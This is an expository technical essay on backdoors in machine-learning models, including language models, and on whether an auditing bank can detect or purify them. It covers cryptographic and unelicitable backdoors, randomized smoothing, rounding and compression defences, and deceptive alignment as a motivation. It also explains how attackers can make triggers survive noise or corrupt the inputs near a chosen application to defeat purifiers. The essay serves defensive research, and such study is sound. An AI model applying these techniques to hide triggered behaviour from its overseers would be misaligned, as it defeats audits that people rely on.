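An attacker who doesn't mind leaving visible traces can plant a backdoor without obfuscation. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026), these functions are compiled directly into the weights instead of being learned through training. No efficient algorithm can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with full access to the weights, but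 the construction is not fully white-box undetectable.

Testers usually look for harmful behaviour in a language model by trying many prompts. If they have the weights, they can also calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to misbehaving. This search relies on partial progress, which a cryptographic lock doesn't provide. Suppose a model computes a one-way function of part of the prompt and switches behaviour only if the result matches a stored value. A guess with 127 of 128 secret bits right fails just as a random one does, so testers can only keep guessing. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit string would take about $10^{22}$ years. The secret must be random, because if the attacker chose a common phrase, someone who found the stored value could test a list of phrases against it.

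Hiding a backdoor is different from preventing others from triggering it. For example, an auditor with the weights can notice the plain signature backdoor but can't trigger it.

Conversely, a white-box undetectable backdoor is sometimes also impossible to trigger without the key. Outsiders can't be noticeably better at finding pairs of nearby inputs with different classifications in Snoogle's model than in an honest one, because such pairs are easy to check and a higher success rate would expose the backdoor. So if outsiders can't find such pairs in honest models, they can't trigger the backdoor without the key either. But if honest models have plenty of ordinary adversarial examples, outsiders can flip decisions without finding Snoogle's mechanism, as they probably can with the cosine backdoor.

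As with the signature verifier, the bank can cut an unexplained circuit out of a language model without knowing the trigger, although it may never learn what the circuit would have done. If Snoogle started from a public model, the bank has a good chance of noticing such a circuit, because it can compare the two models' weights and examine whatever changed. With Kalavasis and colleagues' backdoor, the bank can't identify the circuit, so it has to attempt any repair without knowing which part of the model to change.

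## What undetectability implies for a purifier, and when no purifier beats retraining

If a backdoor is undetectable, a bank that repairs a model without finding the backdoor cannot efficiently confirm that the repair worked, although the backdoor may well be gone. The task mostly determines whether a repair can work at all and whether it can take fewer resources than training a new model.

### Why no test can certify the cleaning

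Let $P$ be an efficient purifier, which takes a model, and perhaps some of the bank's own data, and returns a new model. As before, $h$ is an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. Suppose an auditor $A$ could tell $P(h)$ from $P(\tilde h)$. Then anyone could audit the original models by running $P$ first and $A$ afterwards. This combined auditor is efficient, and its advantage is

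$$\left|\Pr[A(P(h)) = 1] - \Pr[A(P(\tilde h)) = 1]\right|,$$

which undetectability makes negligible. Showing $A$ the model from before the purification doesn't help, because the combined auditor already has that model.

Suppose the bank has a test that passes 99% of purified honest models. The test also passes 99% of purified backdoored models, up to a negligible difference, whether or not $P$ disabled the backdoor. A stricter test would reject purified honest models just as often as purified backdoored ones, again up to a negligible difference.

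If a backdoor is undetectable, an efficient test run after an efficient purifier passes with nearly the same probability whether the original model was backdoored or clean. For a white-box undetectable backdoor, this holds even if the purifier and the test read every weight. For the signature backdoor, it holds only if both only query the model. For a statistically undetectable backdoor, it holds even with unlimited computing time, but the probabilities can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and clean models.

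The same argument also helps the bank, because it can measure accuracy. With 100,000 fresh records, the measured accuracy is off by more than one percentage point with probability below $10^{-8}$. If purified honest models were always at least 95% accurate and purified backdoored ones often fell below 93%, the bank could use this measurement to tell them apart, which undetectability rules out. A purifier that preserves accuracy on honest models therefore also preserves it on undetectably backdoored ones. The bank can establish that a purifier does not harm accuracy by testing it on honest models, but it needs a separate argument that the purifier removes backdoors.

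### Why the backdoor may still be gone

Snoogle could test whether the purification worked by using the backdoor key to turn an application $x$ into the triggering input $x'$, then checking whether $P(\tilde h)$ still gives the desired answer on $x'$. Undetectability limits what people can learn without the key, so we can't use it to predict the result of this test.

At one extreme, a purifier returns every model unchanged and the backdoor survives, while at the other it discards the model and trains a new one on the bank's data, which removes the backdoor. In both cases, nobody without the key can efficiently tell a purified backdoored model from a purified honest one.

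The bank can still test the purifier. It can use a published construction to plant backdoors in its own models, purify them, and try to trigger the backdoors with its own keys. If Snoogle used the same construction on the same kind of model, the purifier should be as likely to work on Snoogle's model, because Snoogle's key comes from the same distribution as the bank's keys. For constructions the bank doesn't know, it needs a theorem about the purifier.

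Undetectable and unremovable are therefore separate properties. Call a backdoor removable if some efficient operation, cheaper than retraining, disables it and keeps the model useful. All four combinations are possible:

- A bank that recognises a signature verifier in the weights can fix its output to "reject", so this backdoor is both detectable and removable.
- The obfuscated classifier of Kalavasis and colleagues is undetectable if honest sellers also obfuscate, but the bank can disable its backdoor by rounding the inputs.
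- Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, construct an obfuscated program that gives a wrong answer on one secret input. This narrower kind of backdoor is undetectable, and no efficient algorithm can repair it even when given the affected input.
- Attaching a truthful note to that program, stating that one of its answers is wrong, makes the backdoor detectable but no easier to remove.

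### Malicious inputs to an honest model

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detecting an attack with neutralising it. They study malicious inputs at inference time and assume the trainer is honest, so their theorems don't cover backdoors, but they show how the two tasks can differ.

In their setting, the trainer produces a model $f$ and may keep some information private. An attacker sees $f$ and submits a batch of inputs. The defender, who has the private information, can respond in one of two ways:

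- In defence by detection, the defender decides whether to raise an alarm. It succeeds if $f$ answers nearly all the inputs correctly or the alarm goes off.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender also supplies its own answers. It succeeds if nearly all of those are correct or the alarm goes off.

Either way, the defender may only rarely raise the alarm on ordinary inputs.

For classification tasks where each input has one correct answer, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the answers of $f$ together with its alarm. A mitigator becomes a detector by comparing its answers with those of $f$ and raising the alarm if they disagree on more than a small share of the batch. This works because if $f$ is wrong on many inputs and the mitigator is right, they must disagree. Both conversions are efficient and increase the error rates by at most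 constant factors.

The equivalence depends partly on a lenient definition of mitigation, which counts a defender as successful if it raises an alarm instead of giving a correct answer. That may suit a bank that can pass suspicious applications to a clerk, but not one that needs an automatic decision every time.

When an input has many valid answers, as in text generation, two good models may give different answers to almost every input, so the comparison no longer works. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind where mitigation is possible and detection is not. Every input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input of level $k$ is another input of level at least $k + \lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$. Each training example contains a digital signature, and an input of level $k$ must carry a short proof that someone holds $k$ different signatures. A model therefore needs on the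 order of $k$ examples to handle level $k$. Half the examples are encrypted, which hides their level.

The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model's answers back into it until the model fails. Each round raises the difficulty level from $k$ to about $k + \sqrt k$, so a model that can handle levels up to 10,000 fails after roughly 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the last input, and no efficient detector can distinguish it from any other encrypted example, even with polynomially more examples than the trainer used. The mitigator can protect the model without recognising this input. With on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ fresh examples, where $K$ is the number used in training, it can improve the model enough to answer the hardest input that the attacker could extract.

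The task is artificial, and the proof needs several strong cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computing on encrypted data. The mitigator's only advantage is having slightly more data than the model under attack.

The comparison trick from classification would also be useful against backdoors. If the bank had a mitigator that returned a clean answer for any single application, it could flag every application on which the suspect model's answer differed. This wouldn't contradict undetectability, because an auditor without the key can't produce triggering inputs, so the revealing differences appear only when Snoogle's customers submit their applications. Even then, a difference might come from an ordinary mistake. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether their equivalence still holds when the trainer is dishonest.

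### Purifiers that must work for every distribution

A purifier that can query the suspect model can choose which inputs to get labels for, whereas someone training from scratch gets labels only for random examples. A 2009 theorem by Feldman, which Goldwasser and colleagues restate in their 2024 paper, implies that this advantage disappears if the purifier has to work for every distribution of inputs.

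The theorem measures the complexity of a class of classifiers by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "approve if income exceeds $t$" have VC dimension 1 because they can label any single income either way, but no such rule approves the lower of two incomes and denies the higher.

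Suppose an algorithm uses queries to find a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one in a class of VC dimension $d$, whatever the distribution. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error it may add and $\delta$ the probability that it may fail. The following procedure achieves the same without queries:

1. Draw a sample $S$ of labelled examples, with size of order $(d\log(d/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.
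2. Run the algorithm as if $S$ were the entire population. Answer queries about inputs in $S$ with their known labels. All other inputs have probability zero in this population, so any answer will do.
3. Return the classifier that the algorithm finds.

Since $S$ is large compared with $d$, every classifier in the class has almost the same error rate on $S$ as on the real population. The procedure takes about as long as the original algorithm, plus the time to draw the sample.

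In their proof sketch, Goldwasser and colleagues make the stronger claim that $S$ gives nearly the right probability for every event. That can't be true, because the event that an input belongs to $S$ has probability 1 under $S$ and may have probability close to 0 in the population. The argument works if the algorithm returns classifiers from the class itself, or from another class with limited VC dimension.

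To apply the theorem to purification, suppose that Snoogle is honest and its model labels every input correctly. The purifier has to handle this case too, and here it is a learning algorithm that can query the correct label of any input. If the purifier works for every distribution, the bank could get an equally accurate model from random examples alone, in about the same time.

A purifier can avoid this limit by assuming something about the distribution. If it only has to work for uniformly random inputs, the conversion fails, because a small sample $S$ is very far from uniform. Suppose each label indicates whether some secret subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and a fraction of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this rule from random examples, but it is easy to learn with queries. The purifiers that Goldwasser and colleagues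 proposed in 2024 rely on assumptions of this kind.

Feldman's theorem also covers only purifiers that access the model through queries. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can read the weights might still beat retraining.

### Labels without a pattern

Knowing the input distribution isn't enough to purify a model if the labels have no pattern. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits and each label is an independent coin flip. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a purifier that receives $k$ labelled examples, makes $q$ queries and returns a new model. Even if the suspect model is correct on every input, the purifier can do no better than store the labels it has received in a table and guess the rest.

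A trainer without queries can fill an equally large table from random examples. On average, $2(k+q)$ random examples contain at least $k+q$ distinct ones, as long as $2(k+q)$ is no more than the number of possible inputs. So the queries save at most about half of the examples. For $n = 30$, a table with a million entries covers less than 0.1% of the inputs, and the new model is wrong almost half the time.

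This bound applies to purifiers that return a whole model. A purifier that only has to label one input $x$ could query the suspect model on $x$ and return its output, but then Snoogle would control the result. To be safe, the purifier must return the same label whether or not Snoogle flipped the label of $x$, so it can't rely on the suspect model's output on $x$. The labels of other inputs carry no information about the label of $x$, so the purifier can only guess unless $x$ is among the bank's own examples.

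Real tasks have some pattern, because otherwise no model could learn them. The bound shows that a purifier needs to exploit that pattern, but it doesn't show how simple the pattern has to be.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues, who worked on this at the Alignment Research Center, consider a defender who has the full description of the model and must decide whether one particular input triggers a backdoor. They define this as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers:

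1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ and a classifier $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. A referee draws a trigger $x^*$ at random from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution overall.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has to say which.

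The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least $1-\delta$. The defender may also draw more inputs from $\mathcal D$, but can label them only with the suspect model.

The attacker must commit to $f$ before learning the trigger, because otherwise defence could be impossible even for very simple classes. One example is the class of classifiers that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, which has VC dimension 1. An attacker who already knew $x^*$ could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, it would see a classifier with one random special input and an unrelated random input to judge, so it could only guess.

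With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal F$ and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

Defence fails when $\varepsilon$ is around $1/d$ because the class can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way. The attacker makes $\mathcal D$ uniform over these inputs, labels them at random, and flips only the label of $x^*$. The flip affects a fraction $1/d$ of the distribution, and the other labels give no information about the correct label of $x^*$.

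When $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the defender can predict the label of the test input from a sample of other inputs labelled by the suspect model. A sample of about $m = 1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. If it includes none, a standard prediction method errs with probability at most $d/m$. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote contradicts the suspect model. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the defender wins about 99.8% of the time, given enough votes.

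The majority vote is also a clean answer, so this defence works as a purifier. The suspect model supplies the labels, so nobody has to collect correct ones. The defence doesn't save computing time, though, because every vote amounts to training a new predictor. The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that every class with an efficient learning algorithm also has an efficient defence.

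They also describe a defence that stays closer to the suspect model $f'$. The defender replaces it with a random classifier $g$ from the class, chosen with probability proportional to

$$Q(g)\, e^{-m|g - f'|}.$$

Here $Q$ is a fixed starting distribution over the class, and $|g - f'|$ is the share of inputs on which $g$ and $f'$ disagree. Swapping $f$ for $f^*$ changes this share by at most $\varepsilon$, and so changes the probability of any replacement by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. The answer on $x^*$ therefore depends very little on whether the attacker tampered with the model. A larger $m$ keeps the replacement closer to the suspect model, which makes it more accurate but also more sensitive to tampering. With a good choice of $m$ and $Q$, this method works almost as well as voting.

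### When efficient defence is impossible

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits have polynomial VC dimension, so a defender with unlimited time nearly always wins against an attacker who changes only one input in $2^n$. But Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender can do barely better than guessing if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs look random to anyone without that key. The key's owner can "puncture" it at an input $x^*$. The punctured key still computes every other output, but the output on $x^*$ looks like a coin flip to anyone who has only the punctured key.

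The attacker's $f$ is an obfuscated program that computes one output bit of this function. For $f^*$, the attacker obfuscates a program that contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for $x^*$. The proof connects the two through an intermediate program, which contains the punctured key and the right answer for $x^*$:

- The intermediate program agrees with $f$ on every input, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
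- The intermediate program differs from $f^*$ only in one stored bit. Since the right bit looks random to anyone with the punctured key, nobody can efficiently tell it from the wrong one.

A defender who knows the trigger $x^*$ still can't repair the program. Attaching a note to the program doesn't help either, for the same reason. The pair $(f^*, x^*)$ looks like $(f, x)$ for a random input $x$, which in turn looks like $(f^*, x)$. So even a defender who knows that the program is $f^*$ can't tell the trigger from an ordinary input. A repair would have to change the answer on the trigger and leave ordinary answers alone, which would tell them apart.

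Retraining fails here too, because no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. The theorem shows that some backdoors defeat every efficient defender, but it gives no example where retraining works and purification can't. For a learnable task, the bank could at least use the voting defence against random triggers, even if Snoogle had obfuscated the model.

### Decision trees and defences that read the mechanism

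For some classes, defence is much easier than learning. A decision tree classifies a string of bits by checking one bit at a time and branching left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues defend trees of polynomial size by checking only how deep the input's leaf is and flagging the input if the leaf is too deep.

Suppose $x^*$ reaches a leaf at depth $\ell$ in $f$ and at depth $\ell^*$ in $f^*$. The two paths check at most $\ell + \ell^*$ bits between them. Any input that matches $x^*$ on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on it as well. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(\ell+\ell^*)}$ of the distribution, which gives

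$$2^{-(\ell + \ell^*)} \le \varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 2^{-34}$, at least one of the leaves must therefore be at depth 17 or more. If $f$ has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most $1000 \cdot 2^{-17}$, or about 0.8%. The attacker chose $f$ without knowing $x^*$, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in $f^*$. A defender who flags inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more misses fewer than 1% of triggers and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

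This takes one evaluation of the tree and no other data. Learning a tree takes many examples or queries, and Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns all polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples.

A mechanistic defence exploits how the model computes its answer. Such a defence is harder to find for more general formulas. For example, looking for a logic gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs can fail. Let the formula $f$ output 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and let $f^*$ also output 1 when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1, so that the two disagree on only one input. Written in the obvious way, $f^*$ contains a part that almost never outputs 1, which would reveal the trigger. But Thomas Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight.

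Christiano and colleagues also construct a class of random functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose. They concede that this class is contrived and leave open whether a natural one has the same property, with polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth as their candidate.

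Their interest in mechanistic defences comes from a different problem, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might learn to cooperate only when it finds cues that it is in training. The rare inputs without those cues would act like triggers, but no referee would have drawn them at random, so the voting defence might not work. A defence that recognised the mechanism behind the change in behaviour might. Knowing how they trained the system could also help developers. In the circuit example, anyone with the original, unpunctured key could spot the wrong answer immediately.

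### What the two approaches assume

Christiano and colleagues worked on backdoor defence at the same time as Goldwasser and colleagues, but the two groups made different assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can do.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Match a classifier in a known class exactly | May be noisy, but lie close to a simple pattern |
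| Distribution of inputs | The attacker chooses it | Nature chooses it, and the defender knows its form |
| Input to classify | Random | The attacker chooses it |
| Correctly labelled examples | None | Available, and some purifiers use them |
| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Required answer | What the original model would return | What a canonical model would return |

A canonical model is a clean model that depends on the task and not on the suspect model. It must be accurate on average but may be wrong on the input in question. This requirement is weaker than recovering the original model's answer, which is one reason Goldwasser and colleagues can let the attacker choose the input.

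The loan applications that trigger Snoogle's backdoor are not random draws from the bank's distribution, so the voting defence's guarantee does not cover them. The 2024 purifiers' guarantees hold even when Snoogle chooses the application, but only if the labels follow one of a few simple patterns and the inputs have a suitable distribution, such as uniformly random bits. Real loan records are unlikely to meet either condition.

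The impossibility results don't settle the bank's case either. Feldman's theorem and the bound for unstructured labels limit purifiers that work through queries, and the circuit attack uses a pseudorandom function that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. If a bank has all the weights of an ordinary network and the attacker chooses the triggers, the bank might be able to clean the model for less than retraining would cost, but neither group of results proves whether it can. Both groups define a backdoor in terms of wrong labels or numbers, so their theorems don't directly apply to language models, which can answer a prompt in many acceptable ways.

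## Cleaning by adding noise to the input

The least demanding purifier that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to its inputs. The bank makes many copies of an application, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the suspect model on all of them and averages the answers. This method, randomized smoothing, comes from research on adversarial examples. The bank can use it by querying the model, without seeing the weights.

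### What the theorem guarantees

Let $h$ be the suspect model, with outputs between $-1$ and $1$. The smoothed model is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb E_t\,[h(x+t)],$$

where $t$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $f^*(x)$ for the average true label of input $x$. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues assumes that $f^*$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and that the inputs are uniform over some region $U$ of finite volume. It then makes two claims:

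- For any two inputs, $|\bar h(x) - \bar h(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|$.
- The average error of $\bar h$ exceeds that of $h$ by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$.

The first claim holds for any model, however Snoogle built it, and doesn't depend on the assumptions about labels or data. If $x$ and $y$ are much closer together than $\sigma$, their noisy copies have nearly the same distribution, so the model's average answers on them must be nearly equal. The inequality is true, although the published proof drops a cross term when it expands a square. Comparing the two Gaussian distributions directly lowers the constant from $e\sqrt2 \approx 3.84$ to $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$.

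The second claim depends on the true labels. The proof sets $h$ and $f^*$ to 0 outside $U$, so $f^*$ also has to fade to 0 towards the edge of $U$. This is a severe condition in high dimensions, where most of a region such as a cube lies close to its edge. However, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the bank can smooth the model, rely on the first claim for robustness, and measure the accuracy on its own data instead of assuming that the second claim holds.

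The bank can only estimate the average, but the number of queries this takes doesn't depend on the size of the input. The bound in the 2022 paper implies that about 106,000 queries give an estimate within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence, and about 1,060 queries give one within 0.1. Either estimate takes little compute for a single loan, but for a million loans even the rougher one takes about a billion queries.

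### How much noise is enough

The guarantee covers changes of length up to about $\sigma$, but the noise moves an input by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. If an input has a million coordinates, the correct answer must therefore stay stable over a distance a thousand times the length of the changes the bank wants to protect against.

For inputs made of bits, the two claims are never useful together. Any two such inputs are at most $\sqrt d$ apart, so if $f^*$ varies by 1 over all inputs, $L$ is at least $1/\sqrt d$ and the bound on the extra error is at least $2\sigma$. Keeping that bound to 0.1 requires $\sigma \le 0.05$, and the first claim then doesn't cover even a single bit flip. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with binary inputs and $L = d^{-3/4}$, but such an $f^*$ is almost constant, varying by at most about 0.03 over million-bit inputs.

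The theorem is more informative for tiny changes to real-valued inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, writing a 512-bit signature into the lowest bits moves the image by at most $\sqrt{512}/255 \approx 0.09$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed score changes by at most 0.28.

Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, which many classifiers would handle badly. The bound on the extra error is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that the noise always moves the input in the direction where $f^*$ changes fastest. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter as evidence that smoothed networks stay accurate in practice. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, which Snoogle may not have done.

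### A signature that survives noise

The plain signature backdoor is much easier to break than the theorem suggests. Suppose the bank flips each bit of an application independently with probability 1%. A 512-bit signature survives intact with probability

$$0.99^{512} \approx 0.006.$$

So at most about 0.6% of the noisy copies trigger the backdoor, which moves the average by no more than 0.012.

Goldwasser and colleagues remark, without proof, that Snoogle can make the backdoor less brittle with an error-correcting code. The simplest code repeats each signature bit and takes a majority vote. With three copies of each bit, the vote is wrong for a given bit with probability 0.0003, and the whole signature survives 86% of the time. With five copies, it survives 99.5% of the time. Three copies are enough for Snoogle, because a backdoor that runs on 86% of the noisy copies of the input controls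 the average.

The noise changes the signed message as well as the signature, so protecting the signature alone isn't enough. In a 10,000-bit application, about 100 bits flip, and even a perfectly recovered signature no longer matches. Snoogle could instead sign a coarse summary of the application that noise rarely alters. It could also sign a short message and encode the message along with the signature, but that would make the backdoor replicable.

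More noise forces Snoogle to change more of the input. Shannon's formula for noisy channels implies that the best possible codes need about 560 positions to carry 512 bits when 1% of the positions flip, 960 when 10% flip, and 2,700 when 25% flip. Snoogle can overcome any flip rate below one half if it can change enough bits unnoticed, and the bank has to keep the rate well below one half for the application to stay legible.

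The same contest arises with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving a smoothed score from $-0.9$ to $0.9$ requires an edit of length at least $3.3\sigma$. In a colour image with 3,072 values and $\sigma = 0.25$, an edit of that length can be spread evenly so that each value changes by only about four grey levels.

The bank is therefore safe from small edits if $\sigma$ is well above the length of any edit the bank would overlook. If Snoogle knows $\sigma$, it can plan for a longer edit. Keeping $\sigma$ secret until delivery helps only a little, because Snoogle can test how much noise its model tolerates and design the backdoor for slightly more noise than that.

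### Noise doesn't remove the cosine backdoor

Smoothing fails in a different way against the backdoor in random cosine features. Its key $s$ reverses the decision at practically every input, including the noisy copies, so

$$\bar h(x+s) = \mathbb E_t\,[h(x+s+t)] \approx -\mathbb E_t\,[h(x+t)] = -\bar h(x).$$

The smoothed model has the same backdoor with the same key, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The robustness guarantee still holds, but here it implies that

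$$|\bar h(x)| \le 0.4\,\frac{\|s\|}{\sigma},$$

up to a small error. If $\sigma$ is ten times the length of the key, every smoothed score is within about 0.04 of zero. The noise makes the key harmless only by wiping out the classifier's answers.

When Collins and colleagues made the hidden layers of their networks thin enough, the real key reversed at least 99.8% of predictions, while a random fake key reversed about half. Since random shifts on that scale already reduce the predictions to coin flips, noise well above the length of the key would do the same, leaving little of the classifier. They did not test smoothing, which they describe as a natural extension that needs only more experiments.

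### Corrupted neighbourhoods

The most serious objection comes from the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues. Smoothing gives the right answer for an application $x^*$ only if the model is right on most inputs near $x^*$. Snoogle can choose an application in advance and make the model wrong on every input near it. The model then gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies, so the average is wrong too.

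This barely reduces accuracy. If inputs are 1,000 random bits and the bank again flips 1% of them, fewer than one noisy copy in ten million differs from $x^*$ in more than 30 places. Yet the inputs within 30 flips of $x^*$ make up less than $10^{-243}$ of all inputs. Snoogle could corrupt the neighbourhoods of a million favoured customers, and no accuracy test would detect it.

This is consistent with the 2022 theorem. The smoothed score stays close to a single wrong value around $x^*$, which satisfies the first claim. The second claim limits only the average error over all inputs, and the neighbourhood of $x^*$ contributes almost nothing to that average. The theorem rules out a large change in the score after a small edit, but this customer doesn't have to edit anything. However, Snoogle must know roughly what the application will look like before it delivers the model.

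Smoothing can even certify the wrong answer. In the standard certificate for smoothed classifiers, which *Authority Backdoor* (2025) also uses, a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies gets the most common label. That label then cannot change within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 99% of the copies near $x^*$ return Snoogle's answer, the bank gets a certificate that this answer is stable up to a distance of $2.3\sigma$. *Authority Backdoor* deliberately uses smoothing to protect a planted mechanism, a lock that makes a stolen model fail without the owner's trigger. The first version of the lock gave way to attackers who reconstructed a working trigger, so its designers used smoothing to make it certifiable.

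A similar weakness affects a defence for semantic communication systems, which use neural networks to send images in compressed form. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) proposes averaging a backdoored transmitter's outputs over noisy inputs, without retraining it. Its analysis assumes that a clean input can't activate the backdoor because it contains no trigger. This assumption fails if an attacker corrupts the model's outputs near a clean input. The 2024 purifiers avoid the problem by querying the model far from $x^*$.

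### Adding noise to the training as well

An attacker can also defeat input smoothing by poisoning the data of an honest training run, as Goldwasser and colleagues note in the 2024 paper. Several recent defences therefore randomise the training too. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) smooths training and inference together as a single procedure.

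*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines noisy inputs with either of two training methods. One adds noise to every gradient step, and the other trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Tests on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets yielded joint guarantees against changes to the training data and to the input.

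These certificates limit how much poisoned data can influence a randomised training run. They don't cover a seller who writes the weights directly.

For language models, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise to the fine-tuning data and the test inputs. If an attacker's change to a text stays within a certain radius, the smoothed model should give the same answer that a cleanly trained model would give to the original text. Again, the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

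### Rounding and re-encoding

Rounding the input is related to smoothing but simpler, and it needs only one model evaluation each time it is applied. If an ordinary input and its triggering version round to the same values, the model must give the same output for both, whatever backdoor it contains.

Ngo and colleagues' image backdoor is a good test case because it hides a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. On images with a valid signature, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.29% to 0.80%. When they misplaced even one pixel of the signature, the backdoor stayed inactive and accuracy remained at 92.29%.

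They did not try noise, rounding or compression, but rounding away the lowest bits would erase the signature, as it would in Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated classifier. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one level, followed by rounding to whole levels, would leave each lowest bit correct only about half the time, so the probability that all 512 survive is below $10^{-150}$.

Rounding does little against a seller who expects it, because Snoogle can write the signature into the lowest bits that the bank keeps. Even a change smaller than the rounding step can survive if it crosses a threshold. For example, if the bank rounds down to multiples of eight, raising a pixel from 127 to 128 raises its rounded value from 120 to 128.

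JPEG compression has the same weakness. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by its frequencies and rounds their strengths to multiples of a chosen step. *Feature Distillation* (2018) shows that this filters out many small perturbations but enlarges those that cross a rounding threshold. The paper proposes rounding the image once when the camera records it and again before classification. The first pass moves every value away from the thresholds, so the second can undo small changes made in between. This defense can't help a bank that gets its scans from the customers it is trying to guard against.

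Experiments with learned triggers give similar results. *Checkerboard* (2026) poisons training images with a fine checkerboard while keeping their labels correct. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the attack's success rate below 1%. A coarser checkerboard, made of lower frequencies, still worked under milder compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) finds that compression can weaken or remove invisible triggers, and develops attacks whose triggers survive it.

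Some backdoors don't depend on the lowest bits. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023) found that reducing the number of colour bits did not affect its attack. Other preprocessing weakened the attack but also considerably damaged clean images, and the attacker could compensate with a stronger trigger.

Very little noise can disable a backdoor if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) studies backdoors that exploit small numerical differences between processors. These backdoors survived input noise of up to about 1,000 times the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers, but quickly stopped working as the noise increased beyond that. In single precision, for values near 1, that limit is about 0.0001, or a thirtieth of a grey level.

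## Cleaning by querying the model at random points

A purifier can query the model at random points instead of adding noise near an application, then work out the answer from the results. This requires the correct answers at different inputs to be related in a known way. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues build such purifiers for three kinds of pattern in the labels.

### Self-correction

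The method comes from work in the 1980s on getting reliable answers out of unreliable programs. Take a program $P$ that should add and subtract modulo $n$, but gives a wrong answer on a randomly chosen 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, pick a random number $u$ and ask the program for

$$P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr).$$

If all three calls are correct, this returns $(x+u)+(y-u) = x+y$. Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so about $0.85^3 = 61\%$ of attempts contain no error. For large $n$, a majority vote over 1,000 attempts with fresh values of $u$ fails with probability below $10^{-11}$, and it doesn't require finding out which inputs the program gets wrong.

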